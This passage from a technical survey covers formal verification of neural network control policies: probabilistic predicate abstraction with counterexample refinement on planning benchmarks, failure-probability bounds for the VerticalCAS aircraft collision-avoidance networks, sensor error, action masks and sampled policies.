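Scherer Putrich and colleagues trained formula networks to imitate neural policies on 26 planning tasks, including Blocksworld, Transport and the Beluga logistics problem. Some networks learned only which action the neural policy chose (classification), and others learned to reproduce all its scores (regression). The features were either individual variable values, such as "$x$ is 3", or conditions taken from the model's guards, goal and failure condition. For verification, they used policy predicate abstraction with Z3 as the solver and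 limits of 24 hours and 16 GB of memory.

| Policy | Features | Average formula length | Runs reaching the goal | Runs failing | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | – | – | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Classification | single values | 47 | 81% | 6% | 0 | 7 | 19 |
| Classification | model conditions | 6 | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Regression | single values | 65 | 52% | 18% | 2 | 3 | 21 |
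| Regression | model conditions | 8 | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Verification finished much more often with short formulas, and model conditions made the formulas shorter. The largest reductions in running time were from 1,523 to 35 seconds and from 22,528 to 43 seconds. Both were for regression networks that the program proved safe, which random testing could not have done.

The counts of decided policies are weaker evidence. Each teacher was a single network, while each formula network in the table was the best of at least six for its task, and Scherer Putrich and colleagues gave priority to those that the program could verify. Most of the additional verdicts were "unsafe", which simulation often reveals faster. Sampling runs alone showed that 18 of the 21 teachers the program left undecided were unsafe. The teachers produced four safe policies, and no kind of formula network produced more.

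A verdict on a formula network also applies only to that network. In Transport, the program proved the regression network safe although its teacher was unsafe. Regression networks can also be worse than their teachers. On several tasks with a truck driving along a two-way line, they reached the goal 50 to 70 percentage points less often.

Scherer Putrich and colleagues argue that users can choose a network separately for each task because they will use it for a long time. Choosing networks first for safety and then for performance gave policies that reached the goal in 82% of runs and failed in 5%. Four of these policies were provably safe, seven were unsafe, and 15 remained undecided after 24 hours.

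## Bounding the failure probability of planning policies

In the proofs for Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, a policy is unsafe if any sequence of outcomes leads to failure, however unlikely. In their 2026 paper, Vinzent and colleagues take the probabilities into account and ask whether the policy can fail with a probability above a risk limit.

The benchmarks were modified so that chance affects safety. Blocks may drop onto the table at random, and a puzzle tile may slide into a forbidden position. In Transport, a failure now means dropping a package, which may happen when the truck loads more than one. The experiments covered 32 instances, each a policy with or without an applicability filter. In every instance the worst-case failure probability was at least 0.1, so a yes-or-no check would have classified all of these policies as unsafe.

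### The question with probabilities

An action in these models can involve two kinds of uncertainty. Several of its operators may be applicable at once, and the model does not specify which one takes effect. Each operator then has several outcomes with known probabilities. An adversary is a rule that picks the operator in each state. The policy $\pi$ is unsafe under a risk limit $\lambda$ if

$$\max_{s_0}\; \max_{\alpha}\; \Pr\nolimits^{\pi,\alpha}(s_0 \text{ leads to failure}) > \lambda,$$

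where $s_0$ ranges over the permitted start states and $\alpha$ over the adversaries. There is no deadline. Because the formula takes the worst start state and the worst adversary, a policy may fail much less often in typical use than this number suggests.

As before, the program groups states by linear conditions, but an abstract transition now leads from a group to a probability distribution over groups. To justify a transition, the solver has to find a single state where the network chooses the action and each outcome falls into the right group. Operators in these tasks have few outcomes, and building the abstraction took only slightly longer than it did without probabilities.

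Grouping states gives the adversary extra choices, because two states in the same group may allow different operators or lead the network to different decisions. The highest failure probability in the abstraction is therefore an upper bound on the real one. If this bound is within the limit, the policy is safe. Vinzent and colleagues compute the bound with a version of the search algorithm LRTDP, which, unlike ordinary value iteration, can find the maximum without building the whole abstraction.

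### A counterexample is a set of paths

If the abstract probability exceeds the limit, the program has to check whether the real policy's failure probability does too. A single path to failure is rarely probable enough to prove this. The agent in the PRISM example fails with probability 0.5, but its most likely path to failure has a probability of only 0.001. To show that the agent exceeds a limit of 0.4, one has to add up the probabilities of its 804 most likely paths to failure.

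*Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) proves that if the failure probability is above the limit, a finite set of failing paths is always enough to show it. As paths are added, their total probability rises towards the true failure probability, so it must pass the limit after finitely many paths. This argument does not hold if the requirement is a failure probability strictly below 0.5. The PRISM agent violates that requirement because its failure probability is exactly 0.5, but any finite set of its failing paths adds up to less than 0.5.

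A shortest-path algorithm can list the paths from most to least likely. The probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities, so if each transition with probability $p$ has length $-\log p$, the total length of a path is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the most likely path is the shortest.

The paths' probabilities can be added only if the same adversary produces all the paths. A counterexample in the abstraction therefore consists of a start group, an adversary that picks one transition in each group, and a set of paths to failure whose total probability exceeds the limit.

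### Two paths without a common start state

Suppose a delivery robot leaves a depot with a load of 1 to 10 kg, in whole kilograms. It arrives at a bridge or at a ramp, each with probability 0.5. A load above 5 kg breaks the bridge with probability 0.6, and a load of 5 kg or less makes the robot slip on the ramp with probability 0.6. Otherwise the robot reaches its goal. The risk limit is 0.5.

If the predicates describe the robot's location but not its load, the start states form one group. The bridge group includes states with heavy loads and the ramp group includes states with light ones, so the abstract adversary can pick the dangerous transition in both.

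| Start | Failure on the bridge | Failure on the ramp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract start group | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Real start, 1 to 5 kg | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Real start, 6 to 10 kg | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Each path is possible on its own, but no load allows both, so the true failure probability is 0.3. Checking the paths one at a time would not show that they are incompatible.

Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, in *Probabilistic CEGAR*, solved this problem for models without neural networks. ("CEGAR" stands for counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.) For each path $i$ with probability $p_i$, the program computes the condition $c_i$ that a start state must meet for the path to be possible. Here the conditions are a load above 5 kg for the bridge and at most 5 kg for the ramp. A weighted solver then looks for the start state with the highest total:

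$$M = \max_{s_0} \sum_{i\,:\,s_0 \text{ satisfies } c_i} p_i.$$

Let $r$ be the abstract failure probability that the collected paths leave out. If $M > \lambda$, the environment allows a failure probability above the limit. If $M + r \le \lambda$, the alarm is false, because even the missing paths could not raise the total above $\lambda$. Otherwise, the program has to collect more paths. In the example, $M = 0.3$ and $r = 0$, so the alarm is false.

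The repair has to separate the start states. Vinzent and colleagues take the best start state that the solver found, say 8 kg. For each path that this state does not allow, they add a start state that does, say 3 kg for the ramp. They then sort the values of each variable and add a bound at every value except the largest, which gives the predicate "load at most 3 kg". Loads of 4 and 5 kg are still grouped with the heavy ones, so the next round produces another false alarm. If the solver then returns 5 kg and 8 kg, the new predicate is "load at most 5 kg". The highest abstract probability falls to 0.3, which proves that the robot is within the limit.

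### Four reasons for a false alarm

With a neural policy, an alarm can be false in further ways. Suppose the load no longer affects the risk on the bridge or the ramp. Driving fast causes a failure with probability 0.6 in both places, and driving slowly is harmless. The network drives fast on the bridge only with a heavy load, and on the ramp only with a light one. Some other policy could drive fast in both places, so the environment now allows a failure probability of 0.6 from any start state. Each path also occurs under the network, but again from different start states.

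| Reason for the false alarm | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The environment rules out a path | The path needs a heavy load, but all runs start with a light one | Weakest preconditions |
| The policy rules out a path | The network drives fast on the bridge only with loads that no run starts with | Witness splitting |
| The environment rules out a common start state | Heavy loads break the bridge, and light loads slip on the ramp | Separate the start states |
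| The policy rules out a common start state | The network drives fast on the bridge with heavy loads and on the ramp with light ones | Separate the start states |

The repairs for single paths are those of the non-probabilistic method. The program does the checks that involve the network last, because they are the most expensive:

1. Collect paths in order of decreasing probability. If the environment rules one out, add predicates and rebuild the abstraction.
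2. When the collected paths might exceed the limit, compute $M$. If no start state can exceed the limit, separate the start states and rebuild. If the result is still open, return to step 1 for more paths.
3. Take the paths that the best start state allows, and test each one with the network. If the policy rules one out, add predicates and rebuild.
4. Search for one start state from which the policy can follow all these paths. If there is one, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, separate the start states and rebuild.

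### An incomplete check that cannot give a wrong verdict

The search in step 4 may overlook a real counterexample. Suppose three paths, P, Q and R, have probability 0.3 each, and the limit is 0.5. The environment allows P and Q from one start state and P and R from another. Both pairs exceed the limit with a total of 0.6, and the solver returns P and Q. If the network never allows P and Q from the same start state, the program classifies the alarm as false, even if the policy can follow P and R.

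An exact check would have to find the highest total over all start states while accounting for the network's equations. Vinzent and colleagues chose the simpler check because few solvers support this.

The mistake slows the program down but cannot lead to a wrong verdict. The program labels a policy safe only if the abstraction's highest failure probability, which is always an upper bound on the real one, is within the limit. It labels a policy unsafe only if it has found a real start state from which the policy's paths to failure have a total probability above the limit. If the search finds no such state, the program makes the groups smaller without giving a verdict.

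The program also needs a rule that guarantees it will stop, because a policy that loops can have infinitely many paths, and step 2 could continue forever. Vinzent and colleagues therefore stop collecting paths when the total is above the limit and the latest path has a probability below 0.00001. By the argument of Han and colleagues, the first condition holds after finitely many paths. The second does too, because at most 100,000 separate paths can each have a probability of 0.00001 or more.

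If the program stops collecting for this reason, it separates start states even though the alarm may be real. It can always separate them because the collected paths together exceed the limit, but no single start state allows enough of them to exceed it. At least two start states must therefore differ in which of the collected paths they allow.

Every repair thus splits a group, so the loop must end, as it did without probabilities. In the extreme case, each group contains a single state and the abstraction matches the policy's real behaviour. The incomplete check then has only one start state to consider, so it cannot miss anything. By contrast, the splitting rule of Hermanns and colleagues is a heuristic that may leave the false counterexample in place, and some of their models have infinitely many states.

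### From one limit to lower and upper bounds

A user may want to know the failure probability itself instead of comparing it with a limit. Each run of the method already bounds this probability from both sides. The highest failure probability in the current abstraction is an upper bound, and the total probability of any paths to failure that the policy can follow from one start state is a lower bound.

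To bring the bounds together, the program starts with a limit of 0 and changes it in steps of 0.05. It raises the limit whenever it shows that the policy exceeds the limit, and lowers it whenever it uses the abstraction to prove that the policy is within the limit. The program keeps its predicates throughout and its collected paths until the next repair. It stops when the bounds are at most 0.05 apart. If it runs out of time, the bounds it has reached are still valid.

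In the first robot example, one real path is enough to exceed a limit of 0. This gives a lower bound of 0.3, which becomes the new limit. Exceeding this limit would take both paths, but the program finds that they have no common start state and separates the loads. The upper bound then falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the search ends because the two bounds are equal.

This gradual search often takes only slightly longer than testing one limit directly. For a four-block policy with 64 neurons per layer, the direct tests took between 7,119 and 7,328 seconds, and the search took 7,553. A direct test can be much faster when the limit is far above the true probability. For a cost-aware policy with 32 neurons, the direct test confirmed a limit of 0.5 in 399 seconds, and the search took 1,145. But with an applicability filter on the same kind of policy, the direct test ran out of time or memory, while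 the search confirmed the limit after 2,056 seconds. The search probably benefited from predicates it had found at lower limits, where a few paths are enough to trigger a repair.

### Half of the instances finished

The program completed its analysis on 16 of the 32 instances within the limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The table shows some of the instances. A dash means the program reached a limit. The path counts come from the 2025 workshop version of the paper by Vinzent and colleagues.

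| Policy (neurons per layer) | Filter | Bounds on the failure probability | Seconds | Largest set of paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring (16) | no | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 | 75 |
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring (16) | yes | 0.41 to 0.65 | – | 74,220 |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware (16) | no | 0.34 to 0.36 | 44 | 305 |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware (16) | yes | 0.34 to 0.42 | – | 104,411 |
| 6 blocks, cost-ignoring (32) | no | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 | 258 |
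| 6 blocks, cost-aware (16) | no | 0.86 to 1 | – | 420,997 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring (64) | yes | 0.95 to 1 | 9,630 | 209,271 |
| Transport (16) | no | 0.10 to 1 | – | 2 |

Only six of the 16 completed analyses give a failure probability well below 1. The other ten show that the policy fails with a probability of at least 0.95 from some start state. That result is conclusive, but a few simulated runs from that start state would have suggested it much sooner. Among the 16 unfinished instances, five have lower and upper bounds less than 0.3 apart. Ten, including all those for Transport, have bounds of 0.1 and 1, which barely narrow the range of possible failure probabilities.

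The bounds don't show how much of the risk a better policy could avoid. For the bridge-maintenance policy, Storm could compare the network's failure probability with the lowest achievable one. The models here were too large for this comparison, so a failure probability of 0.37 may be due to a bad policy or a dangerous task.

### Why the filter makes the analysis harder

Nine of the 13 instances with an applicability filter did not finish, compared with seven of the 19 without one. All four filtered instances that finished have a failure probability of at least 0.95, so the method has not yet closed the bounds for any filtered policy with moderate risk.

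The main obstacle is the number of paths. For the cost-ignoring four-block policy with 16 neurons, the filter raised this number from 75 to 74,220, and the program spent almost all of the 12 hours analysing counterexamples. A filtered policy continues where an unfiltered one would stall, so it probably has many more unlikely ways to fail. The largest set, for an unfiltered policy, had 420,997 paths, so their average probability was at most 2.4 in a million. The rule about paths below 0.00001 did not help because the total had not yet passed the limit.

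Vinzent and colleagues suggest storing such sets compactly. Han and colleagues found counterexamples with millions of paths in a protocol for choosing a leader among four processes. They describe them with regular expressions, so that a loop appears once instead of producing a new path for every lap. In the PRISM example, the expression "stay any number of times, then fail" covers all the paths to failure, and their total probability is $0.001/(1-0.998) = 0.5$.

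For some limits, an analyst can show that a filtered policy's failure probability is too high by checking the policy without the filter. The filter keeps every failing run of the unfiltered policy, with the same probability, so a lower bound on the unfiltered policy's failure probability also holds for the filtered one. The program could not decide whether the filtered cost-aware four-block policy with 32 neurons exceeds a limit of 0.2, but it showed in 428 seconds that the unfiltered policy does. If both instances use the same network, as in the earlier experiments, the filtered policy exceeds the limit too.

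### The comparison with general model checkers

Vinzent and colleagues also ran five general probabilistic model checkers on the 32 instances: Storm, PRISM, Modest, ePMC and PET. They tried several configurations, including decision diagrams, partial exploration and Storm's own form of abstraction refinement. Only one run finished, in which Storm solved a six-block task with a 16-neuron policy in 180 seconds. The new method took less than 80 seconds on the same task.

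These programs cannot read a neural network, so Vinzent and colleagues translated each network into the model checkers' input language as a second component of the model. This component computes the scores in internal steps and then triggers the chosen action. ePMC and Modest could store the neurons' values as real numbers. The other three model checkers needed integers, so their version of the network was rounded and might choose different actions from the original.

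The translation puts the model checkers at a disadvantage because it makes the network's arithmetic part of the environment's behaviour, which adds variables and intermediate steps to every decision. Gross and Spieker avoid this by running the network outside the model checker and giving Storm only the resulting transitions. The comparison did not include a program that works this way. Such a program might also fail on most of these tasks, because listing the reachable states had already exhausted the memory in the 2022 experiments. But Storm's one success shows that at least one policy reaches few enough states for Storm to handle, even with the translated network.

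The results therefore support the narrow conclusion that translating a network into a general modelling language does not work well. The workshop version described the new method as superior to the model checkers, but the abstract of the 2026 paper says only that the encodings were ineffective.

A comparison without networks is fairer, because both programs can then read the same model. Hermanns and colleagues tested their abstraction method against PRISM on communication protocols. On a wireless network model with 12.6 million states, PRISM took 2,024 seconds and the abstraction method took 306. When they raised the maximum sending time from 315 to 9,500 microseconds, PRISM exceeded its two-hour limit, but the abstraction method took 311 seconds because the abstraction stayed the same size. PRISM was faster on a protocol for resending lost messages, where most details mattered, taking 26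 seconds while the abstraction method took 91. Abstraction thus helps when large parts of the model are irrelevant to the property.

### What the small networks imply

As in the earlier experiments, the tested networks are small, with at most 64 neurons per layer. For the unfiltered cost-ignoring policies with four blocks, the analysis took 18 seconds with 16 neurons per layer, 33 seconds with 32, and 7,553 seconds with 64. For the largest network, the analysis needed only five paths and spent almost none of its time on counterexamples, so most of the time must have gone into building the abstraction, where the queries contain the network.

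Three policies are too few to establish a growth rate, particularly since each policy needs its own predicates. There is even less evidence for larger networks. The earlier benchmark set contains nine policies with 64 neurons per layer, but only two of the 32 instances use one of them.

Running a network on a given state is far easier than finding all the states in which it makes a certain choice. COOL-MC could therefore check the much larger bridge-maintenance network, although it had to visit every reachable state. Policy predicate abstraction is useful when the network is small but there are too many states to list. Neither method is currently practical for proving a bound when both the network and the state space are large.

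## Aircraft collision avoidance: continuous states and uncertain observations

The puzzles had finitely many states, though too many to list. An aircraft's altitude and climb rate can take any value within a range, so a verifier has to work with regions of states from the start. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) does this for neural networks that tell a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. It divides the state space into boxes and computes an upper bound on the failure probability for each box. A small change to the calculation accounts for wrong sensor readings.

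### From a lookup table to nine networks

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft. Its designers model an encounter as an MDP, compute a score for every advisory in every state, and store the scores in a large table. Certified aircraft hardware has little memory, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate such tables. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presents VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system inspired by an early version of ACAS X. Its networks take up 103 KB, compared with 1.22 GB for the table, and give the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time.

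The state consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical rates of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time $\tau$ until the horizontal distance falls below 500 feet. Once per second, the system issues one of nine advisories. "Clear of conflict" does not restrict the pilot. The others are "do not climb", "do not descend", "climb" and "descend" (at 1,500 feet per minute or more), and four strengthened versions of the last two. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically. Each previous advisory has its own network, with five hidden layers of 25 neurons and nine outputs.

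Julian and Kochenderfer analysed these networks with a yes-or-no method. They proved that when the other aircraft is in level flight, no near collision is reachable if the pilot's acceleration differs from the assumed values by at most 5 feet per second squared. They could not prove this for a limit of 6. A yes-or-no method has to exclude unlikely pilot behaviour altogether.

Katz and colleagues instead assign probabilities to the pilot's behaviour. In their model, the pilot responds to the previous advisory rather than the current one, and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time after any advisory except "clear of conflict".

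### Which advisories are possible in a cell

A cell is a box that contains a range of values for each continuous variable and a single previous advisory. Cells serve the same purpose as the groups of integer states in Blocksworld. The network may give different advisories at different points of a cell $c$, so the analysis needs the set of all of them:

$$A_c = \{\pi(s) : s \in c\}.$$

To find this set, a program uses a network verifier to check, for each advisory, whether that advisory has the highest score at any point in the cell. Katz and colleagues use ReluVal, which computes ranges for the network's outputs over the whole cell and splits the cell when the ranges are too wide to settle the check.

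Testing random points in each cell is unsafe because it can miss an action, which can make the bound wrong. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) compares sampling with two verifiers on a toy problem with 341,523 cells, in which a car has to gain momentum to climb a hill. Sampling 100 points per cell missed one action in one cell. ReluVal missed none and took 73 seconds. Reluplex, an older verifier, took 16 hours and reported three extra actions that occur only just outside their cells, which loosens the bound but doesn't make it wrong.

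Katz and colleagues begin with one cell that covers the entire input space. The program splits any cell that allows several advisories and is above a minimum size, so small cells accumulate along the boundaries between advisories. Before calling the verifier, the program runs the network at the cell's corners. If the advisories at the corners differ, it splits the cell without calling the verifier, and only in the directions in which neighbouring corners differ. This method took 656 seconds for the full model, compared with an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

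### The upper bound

Suppose advisory $a$ has outcomes $i$ with probabilities $p_i$, and let $C_i(c,a)$ be the cells that outcome $i$ can reach from anywhere in $c$. Cells that overlap the near-collision region have the value 1. For all other cells,

$$V(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \; \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i(c,a)} V(c').$$

The value of a cell is at least the failure probability of every state in it, by induction on the number of seconds left. The advisory $a$ that the network gives in a state $s$ of cell $c$ belongs to $A_c$, and each outcome $i$ leads from $s$ to a state in one of the cells in $C_i(c,a)$. If the value of each of those cells is at least the failure probability of every state in it, then the weighted sum for $a$ is at least the failure probability of $s$, and the maximum over $A_c$ is at least that sum.

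The bound is loose for two reasons. The formula uses the worst advisory in the cell even if the network outputs it only in one corner. It also maps each outcome to the worst reachable cell, although different outcomes may reach those cells only from different starting points. The probabilistic version of policy predicate abstraction is stricter on the second point, because its solver has to find a single state that can produce all the outcomes of a transition.

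### A cell with two possible advisories

Suppose a cell covers the states in which the other aircraft is between 40 feet below and 40 feet above the pilot's own aircraft, which is already descending. Within this cell, the network advises "climb" when the other aircraft is below and "descend" when it is above. The pilot complies with probability 0.8 and does the opposite with probability 0.2.

| Advisory | Value of the next cell if the pilot complies | Value if the pilot does the opposite | Failure probability |
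|---|---|---|---|
| descend | 0.01 | 0.10 | $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.028$ |
| climb | 0.02 or 0.05 | 0.20 | $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.08$ |

The value of the cell is 0.08, the higher of the two results. If we split the cell in the middle, only "descend" is possible in the upper half, so its value is 0.028. Only "climb" is possible in the lower half. If a compliant pilot who starts there can reach only the next cell with value 0.02, the value of the lower half is $0.016 + 0.04 = 0.056$. The split then lowers the bound for every state in the original cell.

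Katz and colleagues decide where to split cells by measuring these two effects while computing the values. The action range is the difference between the worst and the best advisory, here $0.08 - 0.028 = 0.052$. The transition range is the largest difference between cells that the same outcome can reach, here $0.05 - 0.02 = 0.03$. The program splits a cell if either range exceeds a threshold and the cell is still large enough to split.

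### Results for VerticalCAS

In the method's first test, the other aircraft descended steeply at a constant 90 feet per second. The table shows the highest failure probability among all cells 40 seconds before horizontal separation is lost.

| Splitting during the computation | Cells | Seconds | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Transition range above 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
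| Transition range above 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| Transition range above 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| Transition or action range above 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

Most of the looseness in the bound came from the transitions. Splitting cells by action range as well took four times as long and lowered the bound only slightly, probably because the initial partition already followed the boundaries between advisories. A uniform grid at the smallest cell size would have had 236 million cells.

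For the full model, the bound is 0.0605, and the computation took about ten days on nine processor cores. In the worst cell, both aircraft are descending fast and the other aircraft is about 660 feet below. If both start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473.

A 6% risk of a near collision would be unacceptable in service, but the figure assumes that the pilot often does the opposite of what the system advises. In the encounters that Katz and colleagues plotted, the original lookup table had only slightly lower probabilities under the same model, and simulations of the network gave similar ones. This suggests that the assumed pilot behavior contributes more to the result than the network's errors or the size of the cells. The analysis also revealed a mistake in the ranges used to generate the policy.

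### Advisories that are not allowed

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019), the previous advisory restricts the next one, because a strengthened climb order one second after "clear of conflict" could confuse a pilot.

| Previous advisory | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| clear of conflict, do not climb, do not descend | these three, climb, descend |
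| climb, descend | the same five, and both strengthened versions at 1,500 feet per minute |
| any strengthened advisory | all nine |

The lookup table in Kochenderfer's (2011) system contained only valid state-action pairs, so the program could not select an invalid one. But each network can give a forbidden advisory the highest score, so the rule for selecting an advisory needs a mask to exclude forbidden ones.

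Julian and colleagues applied the rule in their analysis by checking only the allowed advisories, but other studies of VerticalCAS did not. Julian and Kochenderfer checked all nine advisories in all nine networks, and *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* discourages abrupt changes only through a penalty in the reward. Katz and colleagues describe no mask, so their bound of 0.0605 applies to networks that may issue any advisory at any time. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still uses VerticalCAS as a test case, with nine networks that each score all nine advisories.

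Anyone who adds the mask has to recompute the sets $A_c$. Deleting the forbidden advisories from the old sets is not enough. Suppose that throughout a cell, a forbidden strengthened climb scores 5, "descend" scores 4 and "climb" scores 3. The old set contains only the strengthened climb, so deletion leaves it empty, but the masked system advises "descend". The correct set is

$$A_c^m = \Big\{\arg\max_{a\,:\,m(s,a)=1} z(s,a) : s \in c\Big\}.$$

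The filter required a lot of computation in Blocksworld because the solver had to work out which actions were applicable. Here it simplifies the queries, because all states in a cell have the same previous advisory and the program can leave the forbidden advisories out of the comparison.

A mask can also depend on more than the last advisory. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the pilot to react up to three seconds late, near collisions became reachable because the network kept reversing its advice. They added a rule that continues the previous advisory whenever the system would reverse a second time, and no near collision was reachable with it. To analyse the rule, they had to include the number of reversals and the recent advisories in the state.

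### Wrong sensor readings

So far, the network has received the true state. Suppose instead that it receives an observation $o$ that differs from the true state by at most $\varepsilon$. The program then collects the advisories for all possible observations:

$$A_c^{\varepsilon} = \{\pi(o) : |o - s| \le \varepsilon \text{ for some } s \in c\}.$$

This set replaces $A_c$ in the formula for $V(c)$, but the transitions still start from the true cell. Gross and colleagues used the same idea for the taxi that could not distinguish fuel levels. Because the formula takes the maximum, the bound holds for random errors, for a sensor that always reads too high, and for an attacker who knows the full situation and picks a new shift every second. The bound may be very pessimistic for random errors.

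In the example, let the altitude reading be wrong by up to 15 feet. If the other aircraft is in the upper half of the cell, the reading is between -15 and 55 feet, so the network may now advise "climb". If climbing from there carries the risk of 0.08 in the table, the value of the upper half rises from 0.028 to 0.08. In the lower half, the network may now advise "descend", but if that carries a risk of only 0.028, the value stays at 0.056. (Errors in later seconds can raise the values of the next cells too, which the example leaves fixed.)

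Marzari and colleagues note that safety and robustness can coincide for a single decision, because checking either one may mean testing whether a small shift in the input can trigger an unsafe action. The two properties can differ over a whole run. The advice in the lower half is not robust, but the error does not raise the bound there.

Julian and Kochenderfer tried this with HorizontalCAS, a companion system that advises turns. Allowing a position error of 5% of the distance made the ReluVal queries take about 100 times as long. They could not prove safety because many cells now allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, and the network might alternate between them until the aircraft collided.

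Real sensor noise may have no strict limit. If each reading's error exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\eta$, an analyst can add $40\eta$ to the bound for an encounter with 40 readings. At $\eta = 0.0001$, this adds 0.004. Kochenderfer's system instead maintains a probability distribution over the possible states and picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

### When the mask uses the wrong reading too

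A mask computed from the true state still works when the network's input is wrong. If a shield blocks "climb" whenever the other aircraft is level or above, "descend" is the only possible advisory in the upper half, whatever the network observes, and the value stays at 0.028.

In practice, the mask usually depends on the same sensors as the network. If the other aircraft is 5 feet above but the sensors place it 10 feet below, the shield permits "climb" and the value is 0.08 again. Sensor error can also make the shield block the action that the true state requires. To include these cases, the analyst treats the mask and the network as one function of the observation and collects its outputs over all possible readings. The bound remains valid for the combined system, but the shield's own guarantee no longer holds.

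The designer can restore the guarantee with a more cautious mask that permits an action only if it would be permitted in every state within $\varepsilon$ of the reading:

$$m_\varepsilon(o,a) = \min_{s\,:\,|s-o| \le \varepsilon} m(s,a).$$

The true state is among these, so the shield never allows an action that it should have blocked, but it may block every action. If it also blocks "descend" whenever the other aircraft is below, neither action is available for readings between -15 and 15 feet. Julian and colleagues found places in VerticalCAS where climbing is acceptable on one side of a single point and descending is acceptable on the other, with no alternative near that point. With any sensor error, a cautious mask would permit no advisory there, so the system needs a fallback.

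With an applicability filter, a wrong sensor reading can let through an action that has no transition in the true state. What happens next depends on how the environment handles such actions. The VerticalCAS rule about previous advisories does not have this problem, because the system stores its last advisory and does not have to sense it.

### Policies that sample their actions

The set $A_c$ is of little use for a policy that samples from a softmax. It always contains every action, so the formula gives a bound for the worst possible policy. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) instead compute how likely each action can be within a region.

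They use an optimisation program to find the lowest and highest logit, $l_a$ and $u_a$, that the network can give each action in the region. The probability of an action is greatest when its own logit is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible, so it is at most

$$\frac{e^{u_a}}{e^{u_a} + \sum_{b \ne a} e^{l_b}}.$$

Exchanging $l$ and $u$ gives the lower limit. The result is an interval MDP whose ranges come from a known network, not from limited data. Its highest failure probability is an upper bound on the real one. If the probability of "climb" in the original example cell is between 0.1 and 0.3, the bound is $0.3 \times 0.08 + 0.7 \times 0.028 = 0.0436$, instead of 0.08 when assuming the worst advisory every time.

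Wide intervals give poor bounds, so the program splits a region until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen amount. It can also save work by merging a region into an earlier one that contains it. Bacci and Parker tested three tasks with networks of two hidden layers and up to 64 neurons per layer:

| Task | Steps | Shape of regions | Merging | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
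| Keep a ball bouncing | 20 | rectangles | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Keep a ball bouncing | 20 | octagons | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | rectangles | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | octagons | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Balance a pendulum | 6 | rectangles | no | 0.057 | 69 |

The first two rows concern the same policy, so a bound of 0.63 may reflect the shape of the regions more than the danger. The cruise control rows also differ in how finely the program split the regions. The step counts were typically the highest the method could handle in three hours.

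*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, 2025) avoids the intervals by changing how the network is trained. Before training, the program divides the state space into "decision units", and the network is trained on these units instead of individual states. All states in a unit then have the same action probabilities, which the program can get by running the network once. In the experiments, this gave tighter bounds over longer horizons than the previous best method. The approach does not help with a network that was trained on exact states.

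### More dimensions

The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For VerticalCAS, including the other aircraft's vertical rate as a variable raised the computation from about 9 core-hours to about 2,160, although the processors and thresholds also differed. The direct approach is infeasible for camera images, because halving the range of each pixel in an 8-by-16 image would produce $2^{128}$ cells.

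Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, avoided this problem for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. They trained a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two inputs for variations such as the visibility of the centre line. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128. The program can then compute the possible steering commands for each cell over all the images that the generator can produce, as it did for all possible sensor readings. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway, but only for those images, which may not include an unusual shadow or skid mark.

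According to Marzari and colleagues' 2026 survey, computation still limits verification over many steps. Over-approximations become looser as the horizon grows, and splitting regions to tighten them can require exponentially many calls to the verifier. Probabilistic methods scale better, but some replace the guarantee for every input with one that holds only with high confidence.
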